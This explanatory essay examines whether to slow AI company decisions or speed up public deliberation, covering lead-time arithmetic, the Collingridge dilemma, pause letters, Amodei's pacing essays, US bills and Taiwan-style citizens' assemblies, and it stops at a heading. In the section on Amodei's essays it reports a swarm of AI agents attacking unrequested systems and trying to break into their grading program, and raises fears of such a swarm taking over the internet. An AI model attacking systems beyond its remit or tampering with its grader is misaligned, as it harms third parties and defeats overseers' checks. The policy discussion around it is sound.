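# Slowing AI Decisions or Speeding Up Public Deliberation

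## Why AI decisions and public deliberation run at different speeds

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make large decisions in weeks or months. The public usually needs a year or more to learn about such a decision, debate it and reach its own view. Some people who worry about this gap, known as the tempo mismatch, want to slow AI decisions through pauses, waiting periods and paced releases. Others want to speed up collective decisions, often with the help of AI tools. Their disagreement continues an argument about speed and democracy that lawyers and political theorists were having well before AI became the main example.

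### AI decisions and deliberation

Most of the AI decisions in dispute concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. When a company decides to train a stronger model, it commits money and computing power and largely determines what the model will be able to do. It also decides when its own staff may start using the model, whether to release it as a product, and whether to publish its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can use published weights to run and alter a copy of the model. The company also writes rules for the model's behaviour, such as which requests to refuse.

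Outsiders get much more warning of some of these choices than of others. A company can start using a model internally without telling anyone. It can also change a model's behaviour rules overnight. Those changes can be reversed later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them.

Deliberation is collective reasoning in which people learn about a question, exchange reasons and may change their minds before a decision. It aims at considered judgement, the view a person holds after learning and discussion, rather than a first reaction in a poll. Because a whole country is too large to deliberate together, organisers often convene a mini-public, a small group of citizens drawn by lot to mirror the population. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of such exercises that includes only those that met for at least one full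 day, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database (2023)*. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public that meets over several days or months and issues recommendations. The British charity Involve's *What does the standard say?* gives the standard for an assembly as at least 30 hours over four days, with separate phases for learning, deliberating and deciding, and time between meetings for reflection.

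Some of the slowness of public deliberation is intentional. A 2017 essay in The Brooklyn Rail distinguishes slowness that is part of democracy's design from slowness caused by its malfunctioning, and holds that impatience with the second kind is fair. Three weeks for members to think over a witness's testimony are part of deliberation, unlike three weeks spent waiting for someone to sign a venue contract.

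### The lead-time condition

Whether a deliberation can inform a particular decision depends on three lengths of time. Lead time (L) runs from the point at which people can know that an AI decision is coming to the point at which it takes effect. Deliberation time (D) runs from commissioning a deliberation to delivering its conclusions. Uptake is what a company or government then does with the conclusions, and uptake time (U) is how long that takes. The deliberation can inform the decision only if

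D + U ≤ L.

Suppose a company gives two months' notice (L) that it will release a new model, and a government responds by commissioning a citizens' assembly that takes twelve months (D). If the company needs another month to act on the recommendations (U), D + U is thirteen months, and the company finishes acting on them eleven months after the release. Even an excellent assembly would be too late to affect this release, though it might help with the next model.

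Twelve months is realistic for a full citizens' assembly. In OECD data from 2020, Česnulaitytė counted six, all in Canada and Ireland, which averaged 90 members, about 19 days of meetings and 47 weeks from the first meeting to the last. Preparation takes additional time. In the same body of work, Chwalisz found that about half of the processes with known preparation times needed twelve weeks or more before members first met, and nearly all needed at least five. Smaller formats are much faster, but still too slow for the two months in the example. The common citizens' jury, or citizens' panel, averages 4.1 days of meetings over five weeks. With five weeks of preparation, it takes ten weeks, while two months is just under nine, and the company would still need time to read the result.

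There are three ways to meet the condition, and the example puts a price on each:

- Lengthen the lead time. The company announces the release thirteen months ahead, or holds the model back for eleven months longer than it planned.
- Shorten the deliberation. With one month set aside for uptake, everything from recruiting members to writing up their recommendations has to fit into the other month.
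- Start earlier. The government commissions the assembly eleven months before the company announces anything, so members must discuss a kind of release and not a particular model.

These approaches can be combined. Four months' notice, a five-month deliberation that began two months before the announcement, and a month for uptake would also meet the condition, without requiring any one party to give up very much.

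The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because a company can receive good advice in time and still ignore it. The arithmetic also treats a decision as a single moment. That fits the publication of model weights better than it fits behaviour rules that the company revises every few months, since late advice on those rules can still shape the next revision.

### The Collingridge dilemma

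Of the three, starting earlier seems to require the least sacrifice, since the assembly can deliberate in full without delaying the company. But it faces a problem familiar since David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote the book's central claim in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: people can still control a technology early in its life but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) gives a shorter version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

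The second half of the dilemma is partly political. As a technology spreads, people build businesses and habits around it, which gives them reasons to defend it. An assembly that meets a year before a release is discussing a model that nobody has tested, while one that meets a year after has plenty of evidence but also faces many users and firms who would lose by any change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, recasts the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and argues that experience refutes the starkest version of it. Rich democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe, often because the new technology posed a familiar hazard. Chemists know what a car's exhaust does, for example, whatever engine the car has. Regulation still came late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but it did catch up. The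 article cautions that this pattern holds only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. It also lists risks that societies have handled badly, including those that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation and those from capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions well, so the record on car exhaust is only modestly reassuring.

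Collingridge thought control was still possible and proposed several remedies. Genus and Stirling find that later writers have taken up one of them, favoring decisions that people can correct if they prove mistaken, but have undervalued others, such as keeping several technical options open. They also point out that the knowledge people need to avoid a big mistake may concern a class of similar decisions, and people can have that knowledge before they know how the particular technology works. An assembly could therefore have started early by saying what evidence a company should produce before releasing any model that might help someone make a weapon, even though it could not have judged an unbuilt model's skill at chemistry.

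### The pacing problem

Lawyers call a related difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as one "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Courts have faced it as much as legislatures have. In 2001, the American appeals judges in the Microsoft antitrust case ruled on conduct from six years earlier and remarked that this was a long time in the computer industry.

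The pacing problem and the tempo mismatch overlap, but solving one can make the other worse. A government that let a minister regulate AI by decree would keep up with the technology, but the public would not have deliberated about any of the rules.

Specialists in AI policy mostly expect governments to fall behind. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to map where experts disagree and why. They invited 203 people who work on European AI policy, and 22 answered the first round in April and May 2024. Of these, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation, while the rest chose the middle of the scale. Most respondents (86%) considered this undesirable.

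Eighty-one per cent of the 22-member panel is only eighteen people, and only two of the 22 worked in industry. The figure shows what a small group of policy specialists expected in 2024, but it cannot show that they were right. Their comments are more useful than the headline figure. One expert pointed out that the European Union's AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature, an example of the Collingridge dilemma in lawmaking. Another argued that laws don't need to keep up with each invention, because regulation sets out values that new technologies have to fit. Europe's data protection law and AI Act are both written to avoid depending on particular technologies.

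That objection has some force against the pacing problem, but it helps public deliberation less, because somebody still has to decide what the general values require of a given model in a given month. Most of the panel thought new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance were highly desirable, but rated their chances much lower. When panel members had to rank priorities in the survey, citizen participation came last.

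### Wolin, Scheuerman and Rosa

The political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued in 1997 that political time had fallen out of step with the economy and popular culture. Those run on innovation and replacement, whereas democratic politics requires hearing many interests and bringing them to some settlement. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa later called the result desynchronisation. Rosa argues that deliberation needs time, while faster change in technology and markets leaves politics less time to settle each issue. Rosa contrasts this with an earlier modern age, which, in Zantvoort's summary, changed slowly enough for people to make plans and steer by them, whereas now they can only "surf".

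William Scheuerman, an American political scientist, asked who gains when society speeds up. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* borrows from Rosa a division of acceleration into three kinds: technical processes get faster, social arrangements such as occupations change more often, and people cram more into a day. The first kind includes the pace of invention, which matters most for AI. Scheuerman worries that a fast-moving society favours quick and rather undemocratic ways of adapting constitutions over reform through broad popular debate. *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* extends the worry to the separation of powers. Its designers meant the executive to act quickly, and legislatures and courts to take their time, so high speed shifts power towards the executive.

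When deliberation is too slow, whoever can act soonest makes the decision. In Scheuerman's case that is a president or a cabinet. With a frontier model it is usually the management of the company that built it. The Delphi panel seems to have expected something similar. Ojanen and colleagues interpret its answers as an expectation that fast deployment will favour market-led technocratic governance.

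The theory is less secure as social science. In *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal on this subject, Van Kersbergen says social acceleration theory is rich but lacks causal and empirical precision. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and ‘Slow Democracy’*, goes further and denies any link between speed and loss of control. Governments can regulate very fast private investment decisions, yet they have struggled for decades with global warming, which is slow. On this view, whether governments keep control depends on the case, and theorists who blame speed in general overlook what particular governments can do.

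Saward also warns against simply speeding up democracy to match a high-speed society. The quickest version is the one that consults the fewest people, and at some point it stops being democracy. Saward instead sketches a political system designed to be slow only in places, which can include citizens' juries, referendums in several stages, and formal delays that leave room for public comment or a pilot project. Lead time can be designed too. The company in the example chose to give two months' notice, and it or a legislature could have chosen a different notice period.

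## The case for slowing AI decisions

Delaying an AI decision is the most direct way to lengthen its lead time. People who favor delay give two reasons, often together. Safety researchers need time to learn how to keep stronger models under control, and the public needs time to decide what it wants from them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave both reasons in mid-2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

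The safety reason and the democratic reason for a delay set different conditions for ending it. If researchers showed tomorrow that they could fully control a new model, the safety reason for holding it back would be gone, but people might still not want a machine that does most office work. If the public deliberated for a year and came out in favour of the model, it would be no safer than before. The work during the delay would also fall to engineers if the aim were safety, and to citizens if it were democratic. Somebody who supports a delay for safety's sake can therefore accept one in which the public does nothing, and most of the proposals since 2023 are of that kind.

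### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. No leading lab paused. Part of the signatories' argument was that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about such powerful systems. Under their plan for the six months, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols while developers and policymakers sped up regulation, but the public had no task.

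Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

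That is a fair point against the safety reason, but it hardly weakens the democratic one. Citizens could have discussed who should make decisions about AI, or how much of their work they wanted it to do, without a deceptive model to examine. They would have had to guess more than today, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts, but the question of who decides depends less on technical detail than most.

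The Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter statement in October 2025. This time the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Each reason for delay has its own condition, and both must be met. The signatories did not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. A government could measure public buy-in with an opinion poll, a referendum or a citizens' assembly, and the results could easily differ.

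### Politicians, protesters and employees

Among American politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders has made the democratic case most directly. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on building data centres for AI, partly to give democracy a chance to catch up. A moratorium would slow AI decisions only indirectly. Companies could keep training and releasing models in existing data centres, and would be constrained only when they needed more computing power than those could supply.

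In September 2026, US Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed backed a pause on AI development for safety reasons. He wanted to be sure that "the pace of development isn't outpacing the pace of risk", according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). Presumably he was worried that protection against the risk would lag behind. Street protesters have also called for a pause. A photograph accompanying *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) shows demonstrators marching between AI companies' London offices to demand one until the law provides safety measures and democratic controls.

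People inside the companies have made more cautious requests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They feared that companies would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They made this request because those tools do not exist and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

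The employees wanted to be able to slow down later if necessary. They thought that industry, government and "society at large" might all need more time, but the uses they listed for it were addressing new risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Some signers added broader reasons in personal comments. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how large numbers of people and AI systems affect one another, which is closer to what the public would need to know before deciding anything.

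Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain why the employees chose the word "pace". He said that pausing means to "step on the brakes", while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless the driver can switch it off. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Eth's view that almost all the signers want better chatbots, doctors and science, but do not want superintelligence in 2027.

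### Amodei's two essays

Before proposing any slowdown, Amodei had written about how much more slowly political institutions move than AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, responded to two developments that summer. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

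"We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Amodei concluded, and set out three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that an employee has, so that somebody independent can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, and Gardels reports that Amodei wants exemptions from antitrust law.
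3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and without waiting for rivals. It could not take the other two alone.

The main reason for the plan is safety. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment. He gives the democratic reason later and more briefly, saying that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. But none of the three steps makes anyone responsible for organising that deliberation or requires companies to wait for its result.

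Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the essay (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Others suspected a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya called the essay a case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's premise that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf's complaint is the more serious one for the democratic reason for slowing down, because a company that slows itself down, however sincerely, has still made the decision alone and can reverse it alone.

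In November the second essay went some way towards answering this by proposing a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, first rejects a general halt. Stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, because the benefits are great, and because Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely. ("If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop.") Then come five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

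- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, and can also block training and internal use, through a defined administrative process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan becomes a legal duty.
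- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** When a company has a significantly more capable model, it may not use it to improve future frontier models for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could make the period much longer.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach certain capability thresholds, developers may not train or deploy them without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

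For the last of these, Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both measures but more enthusiastic about blocking models, since that gives companies a reason to build safer ones. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when to step in, if Congress gave it the power.

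All five principles serve safety. They also show that Amodei's rejection of a pause is narrower than it sounds, because he rejects only stopping everything. A rule that halts a model's training until its safeguards improve is a pause on that model, with a condition for ending it.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. This would give the public more of a say, because voters could also press their state governments for stricter rules.

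Anthropic also announced delays of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, although its staff can still use the model for safety and security work. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

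The pretraining delay helped Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, as Ortutay (2026) also reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company claimed to need six weeks and put them to use, which is fairly good evidence for the safety reason but no evidence either way for the democratic one. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, the last day of the month in which pretraining should have begun, so the public had at most two months' notice of the new start, and nobody had invited it to do anything.

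### The AI Futures Project's reply

A day later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied that Amodei was moving in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Because the United States is nowhere near many years ahead of China, the group thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement.

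The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Whether the two countries could verify such a deal is a separate coordination problem.

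Lifland also estimated that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With Anthropic's 14-day wait in place throughout, the delays would shrink to about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while all other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

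These are medians from wide distributions, and people who already favoured a longer slowdown built the forecasting model, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The gap between six weeks and a few days is more convincing. Researchers who can't start a pretraining run have plenty of other ways to improve a model, so delaying one step may slow AI development as a whole very little.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to limit capability growth. Amodei prefers a rule that requires somebody to judge whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities. Lifland doubts that risk assessment is good enough to keep those judgements from being contested. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on computing power for AI research. Setting the cap is a political decision that a citizens' assembly could conceivably make. An inspector can then check whether a company has exceeded the cap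 without having to judge whether its model is safe.

### The bills in Congress

American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and may pass a bill, although the White House could be unreceptive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication *Transformer*, compares the three main proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

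Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

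### Comparing the instruments

The bills, the letters and Amodei's essays use the word "slow" for quite different things. The mildest is a staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few users before everyone else. Companies already do this voluntarily. For example, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages over most of 2019, starting with the smallest version.

| Instrument | What it delays | Who triggers it | What ends it | Must anyone deliberate meanwhile? |
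|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause, as in the 2023 letter | Training of models above a set level | The labs together, or governments | The calendar | No |
| Conditional pause, as in the 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Governments | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | The public must reach a view, but in no set way |
| Limit on capability growth, as in the SAFE AI Act draft | Stronger models, or the research behind them | A government agency | Better safeguards, or a higher limit | Officials only |
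| Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model | A company that wants to release one | The regulator's consent | Officials only |
| Waiting period, as in Amodei's fourth principle | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A company that finishes a significantly stronger model | A set number of days, which an agency may extend | No |
| Staged release | Wider access to a finished model | The company | The company's own judgement | No |

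The conditional pause is the only proposal in which the end of the delay depends partly on the public's view. Under the others, as drafted so far, the delay would end on schedule even if everyone outside the companies and agencies ignored the matter. But they could be drafted differently. For example, Congress could add public deliberation to approval before release by requiring the regulator to commission a citizens' panel, and answer its recommendations in public, before approving a certain kind of model. The conditional pause, however, could last indefinitely if nobody knows how to test its condition, or a government could declare the condition met whenever that was convenient.

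When the delay happens also matters. Delaying pretraining gives citizens more time to discuss a model that does not exist yet. A delay between training and release is more useful to them, because testers can then describe what the model does, and few customers and businesses depend on it yet. This is the most promising way for a slowdown to address the Collingridge dilemma, and approval before release and staged release both use it. The waiting period in Amodei's fourth principle falls at the same point, but it is meant to keep the model out of AI research, and a company could sell the model to the public in the meantime.

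The instruments also differ in whether they allow enough time for public deliberation. Sixty days is too short for a ten-week citizens' panel, and ninety leaves less than three weeks for a company or agency to respond. Anthropic's 14 days would not be long enough to send out the invitations. A full citizens' assembly takes about 59 weeks including preparation, which is longer than the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for but well within two years. The AI Futures Project's slowdown would be many times longer than an assembly needs. In each case the extra time helps only if the public knows from the start that the decision is coming.

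For the same reason, the most usable period for deliberation in any of these proposals may be one that its drafters probably did not intend for that purpose. The 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures started would be long enough for a full assembly to advise the new regulator on how fast capabilities should grow, and would leave the regulator about four months to respond. But those measures would not slow AI development in the meantime. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028, about a year after the end of the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

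## The case for speeding up collective decisions

Anthropic's six-week delay is too short for an ordinary citizens' panel, and nobody knows whether governments will agree on a longer one. Some people therefore want to work on the other side of the lead-time condition and make collective decisions faster. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies will not wait for the public, or not for long enough.
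2. When companies and officials decide about AI without the public, their decisions are worse and less legitimate.
3. Collective decisions are slow partly because of old habits and old tools.
4. The remedy is therefore to make collective decisions faster.

People who call for faster collective decisions mean two different things. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want faster public deliberation. Amodei, in a June 2026 essay, and the policy writer Karen Kornbluh want lawmakers and regulators to act faster.

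### The premises

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives general reasons in *d/acc* (2025) to doubt that anyone will wait. He writes that technology has done people so much good overall that any delay does great harm. He also considers holding back unstable, because whoever cheats most, and can plausibly deny it, gets ahead. He grants that slowing down has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation so far, but does not expect it to work forever. Tang similarly told the AI Now Institute that criminals would continue online fraud even if every country at an AI summit signed a treaty against it.

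Since then, Anthropic has shown that a leading company will sometimes wait a little. But no company has held a model back for the 59 weeks or so that a full citizens' assembly needs. The weaker version of the premise, that any wait will be too short, therefore still looks sound.

Landemore is the main defender of the claim about legitimacy. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore objects that their appeal mentioned society only as a beneficiary. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, a visiting fellow at Georgetown University, links this kind of exclusion to Americans' anxiety about AI.

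Excluding the public may also make decisions worse. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argue in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that citizens chosen by lot have very varied life experience, so their recommendations come closer to what the population wants and people accept them more readily. Those are reasonable measures of a better decision, but they don't cover safety, because a well-informed assembly could still favour a release that turned out to be dangerous.

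The claim about habits and tools comes mostly from Tang, who in SayIt's *Oxford Union Talk* (2025) describes democracy as a technology that people can keep upgrading for "higher bandwidth and lower latency". Bandwidth is how much people can tell their government, and latency is how long they wait for a result. In Graham's interview transcript, *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Tang estimates that a voter sends one to three bits of information every four years. Kornbluh makes a similar complaint about lawmaking in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), writing that democracy can still control AI "only if it leaves old habits behind".

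Letting more people deliberate together does not necessarily speed up their decisions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, expects AI to make structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people where organisers once managed dozens, but an assembly of 10,000 could easily take as long as one of 100. Weinberg also thinks democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such discussions properly. If so, better software would remove only some of the delay.

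### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, who works at Yale and Oxford, proposed a slow process in her 2023 article with Andrew Sorota and Tang. The United Nations would commission a global assembly to agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote policies to suit their own countries. She still thinks something like this would be right if the world had a few years to spare. But in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, she wrote that "we may not have that much time" and set out a plan with three tiers that run at different speeds.

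The fastest tier is a global consultation that AI companies would run through their own chatbots. Landemore chose the companies because nobody else can reach so many people at once. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI each had roughly a billion monthly users. The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. The companies' best models would then turn the answers into a short statement that most people could accept, with an interim draft ready within months. The companies could also report the results by region, because a global average would hide disagreements. For example, Western respondents might care most about data privacy, while people in Africa and India might care most about development and control of their own data.

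In the middle tier, people would talk to each other live online, with AI facilitators. They would test the first draft, correct the models' reasons for it, and sometimes replace its recommendations. Landemore expects this to take longer to organise but still fit the time available, though she gives no figure.

The slowest tier would take several years. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, online and in person, along with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The world would then have at least a first draft if time were very short. With more time, the slower tiers would take over before anyone treated that draft as settled.

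Deliberation would not begin until the live discussions, because in the consultation each person would talk only to a machine and hear nobody else's reasons. Landemore's proposal therefore offers, within months, a very large survey with open-ended questions, which she wants people to treat as a starting point.

She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users may not represent humanity. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion without declaring the documents void.

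This is a good reason not to demand a perfect process before starting. But the correction took generations, and Landemore wants the quick consultation because time may be short. If it is, there will be no time for the slower tiers that were supposed to make the text legitimate. Landemore replies that an imperfect draft would still be better than letting a few companies and governments decide for everyone. That is plausible as long as the companies do not cite a quick consultation as proof that the public has agreed with them.

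They would also control the models that summarised the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few companies would still control all the models.

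The finished text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She hopes that countries and companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and chip-sharing arrangements, although somebody would have to organise those penalties. On the lead-time condition, her plan could cut the time to a first result to a few months, but it leaves uptake almost completely open. If the norm took decades to gain influence, a company planning a release next spring could safely ignore it.

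### The plurality movement

Tang also leads a movement called plurality with the economist Glen Weyl. Weyl and Tang, in *Plurality*, look for a path between techno-libertarianism and centralised control of AI. Buterin describes the politics behind it in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), a long review of the book. Weyl sees three rival ideologies:

- **Technocracy.** AI and a small elite run society and make sure that everyone gets a share of the proceeds.
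- **Libertarianism.** Entrepreneurs start the important projects, and people protect themselves mainly through property rights and the freedom to leave.
- **Plurality.** Very large numbers of people use digital tools to tell one another and their governments what they want, and so reach better decisions.

Weyl fears that technocracy leads to authoritarianism and libertarianism to conflict. He also fears that what he calls "old-world democracy" will stagnate and lose ground to the other two. This gives the plurality movement a reason to want faster democratic decisions even when no AI release is imminent.

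Tang's best evidence comes from Taiwan, where fake advertisements used celebrities' faces to cheat people. The government wanted to stop them, but earlier attempts to give officials more power had failed because people feared censorship. In March 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. Thousands of people volunteered, and organisers drew 447 of them by lot to mirror the population and discuss the problem online in small groups. More than 85% supported making advertisers prove their identity. The government published draft laws in May, and parliament passed them by July.

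Four months from an assembly to a law is very fast. "It's actually faster if you ask everybody", Tang says in Sun's *doing DOGE right (ft. audrey tang)*. Tang attributes the speed to the assembly finding proposals that people of every party could accept, which left little to fight about in parliament. If Tang is right, a government can save more time adopting proposals than it spends on deliberation.

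Fraud was an unusually easy subject, though, because, as Tang points out, no political faction favours it. A new AI model has many supporters, including the company that built it and customers waiting to use it, and they might fight an assembly's recommendations all the way through parliament. Taiwan's assembly also didn't have to finish before a release date, because the advertisements were already online.

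Tang has also slowed some things down. As a minister, Tang extended the public comment period for new regulations from 7 or 14 days to 60. Tang thinks the longer period reduced later resistance and won the trust of civil servants, some of whom probably used it to explain anonymously what was blocking reform. When people complained that the tax-filing software was hard to use on Macs, the finance ministry invited them to help design the next version.

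Much of the speed came from having a permanent system. Anyone in Taiwan who collects 5,000 digital signatures can start a public conversation on a government platform, without finding software and facilitators or proving that the subject deserves a special project. California has been building a similar system, Engaged California. The state first used it to consult residents about recovery from the Los Angeles fires, and later about AI's effects on work. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels treats it as a working example of Landemore's middle tier. Tang says a bill to make Engaged California permanent is going through the state legislature.

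Other governments have had less success. In GovInsider's *Taiwan’s first digital minister on building a trustworthy public system*, Tang says consultations have gone badly where governments ran them without civic groups as partners, or without assuring participants that nobody would profile or manipulate them. A government that starts without public trust should therefore expect to spend time earning it before consultation speeds up decisions.

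Tang refuses to choose between slowing AI and racing ahead. Tang told Graham's interviewer that some people want a bigger brake and others a bigger accelerator, but that society first needs "a bigger steering wheel". The metaphor gives no reason to avoid slowing AI, since drivers steer more easily at lower speeds.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

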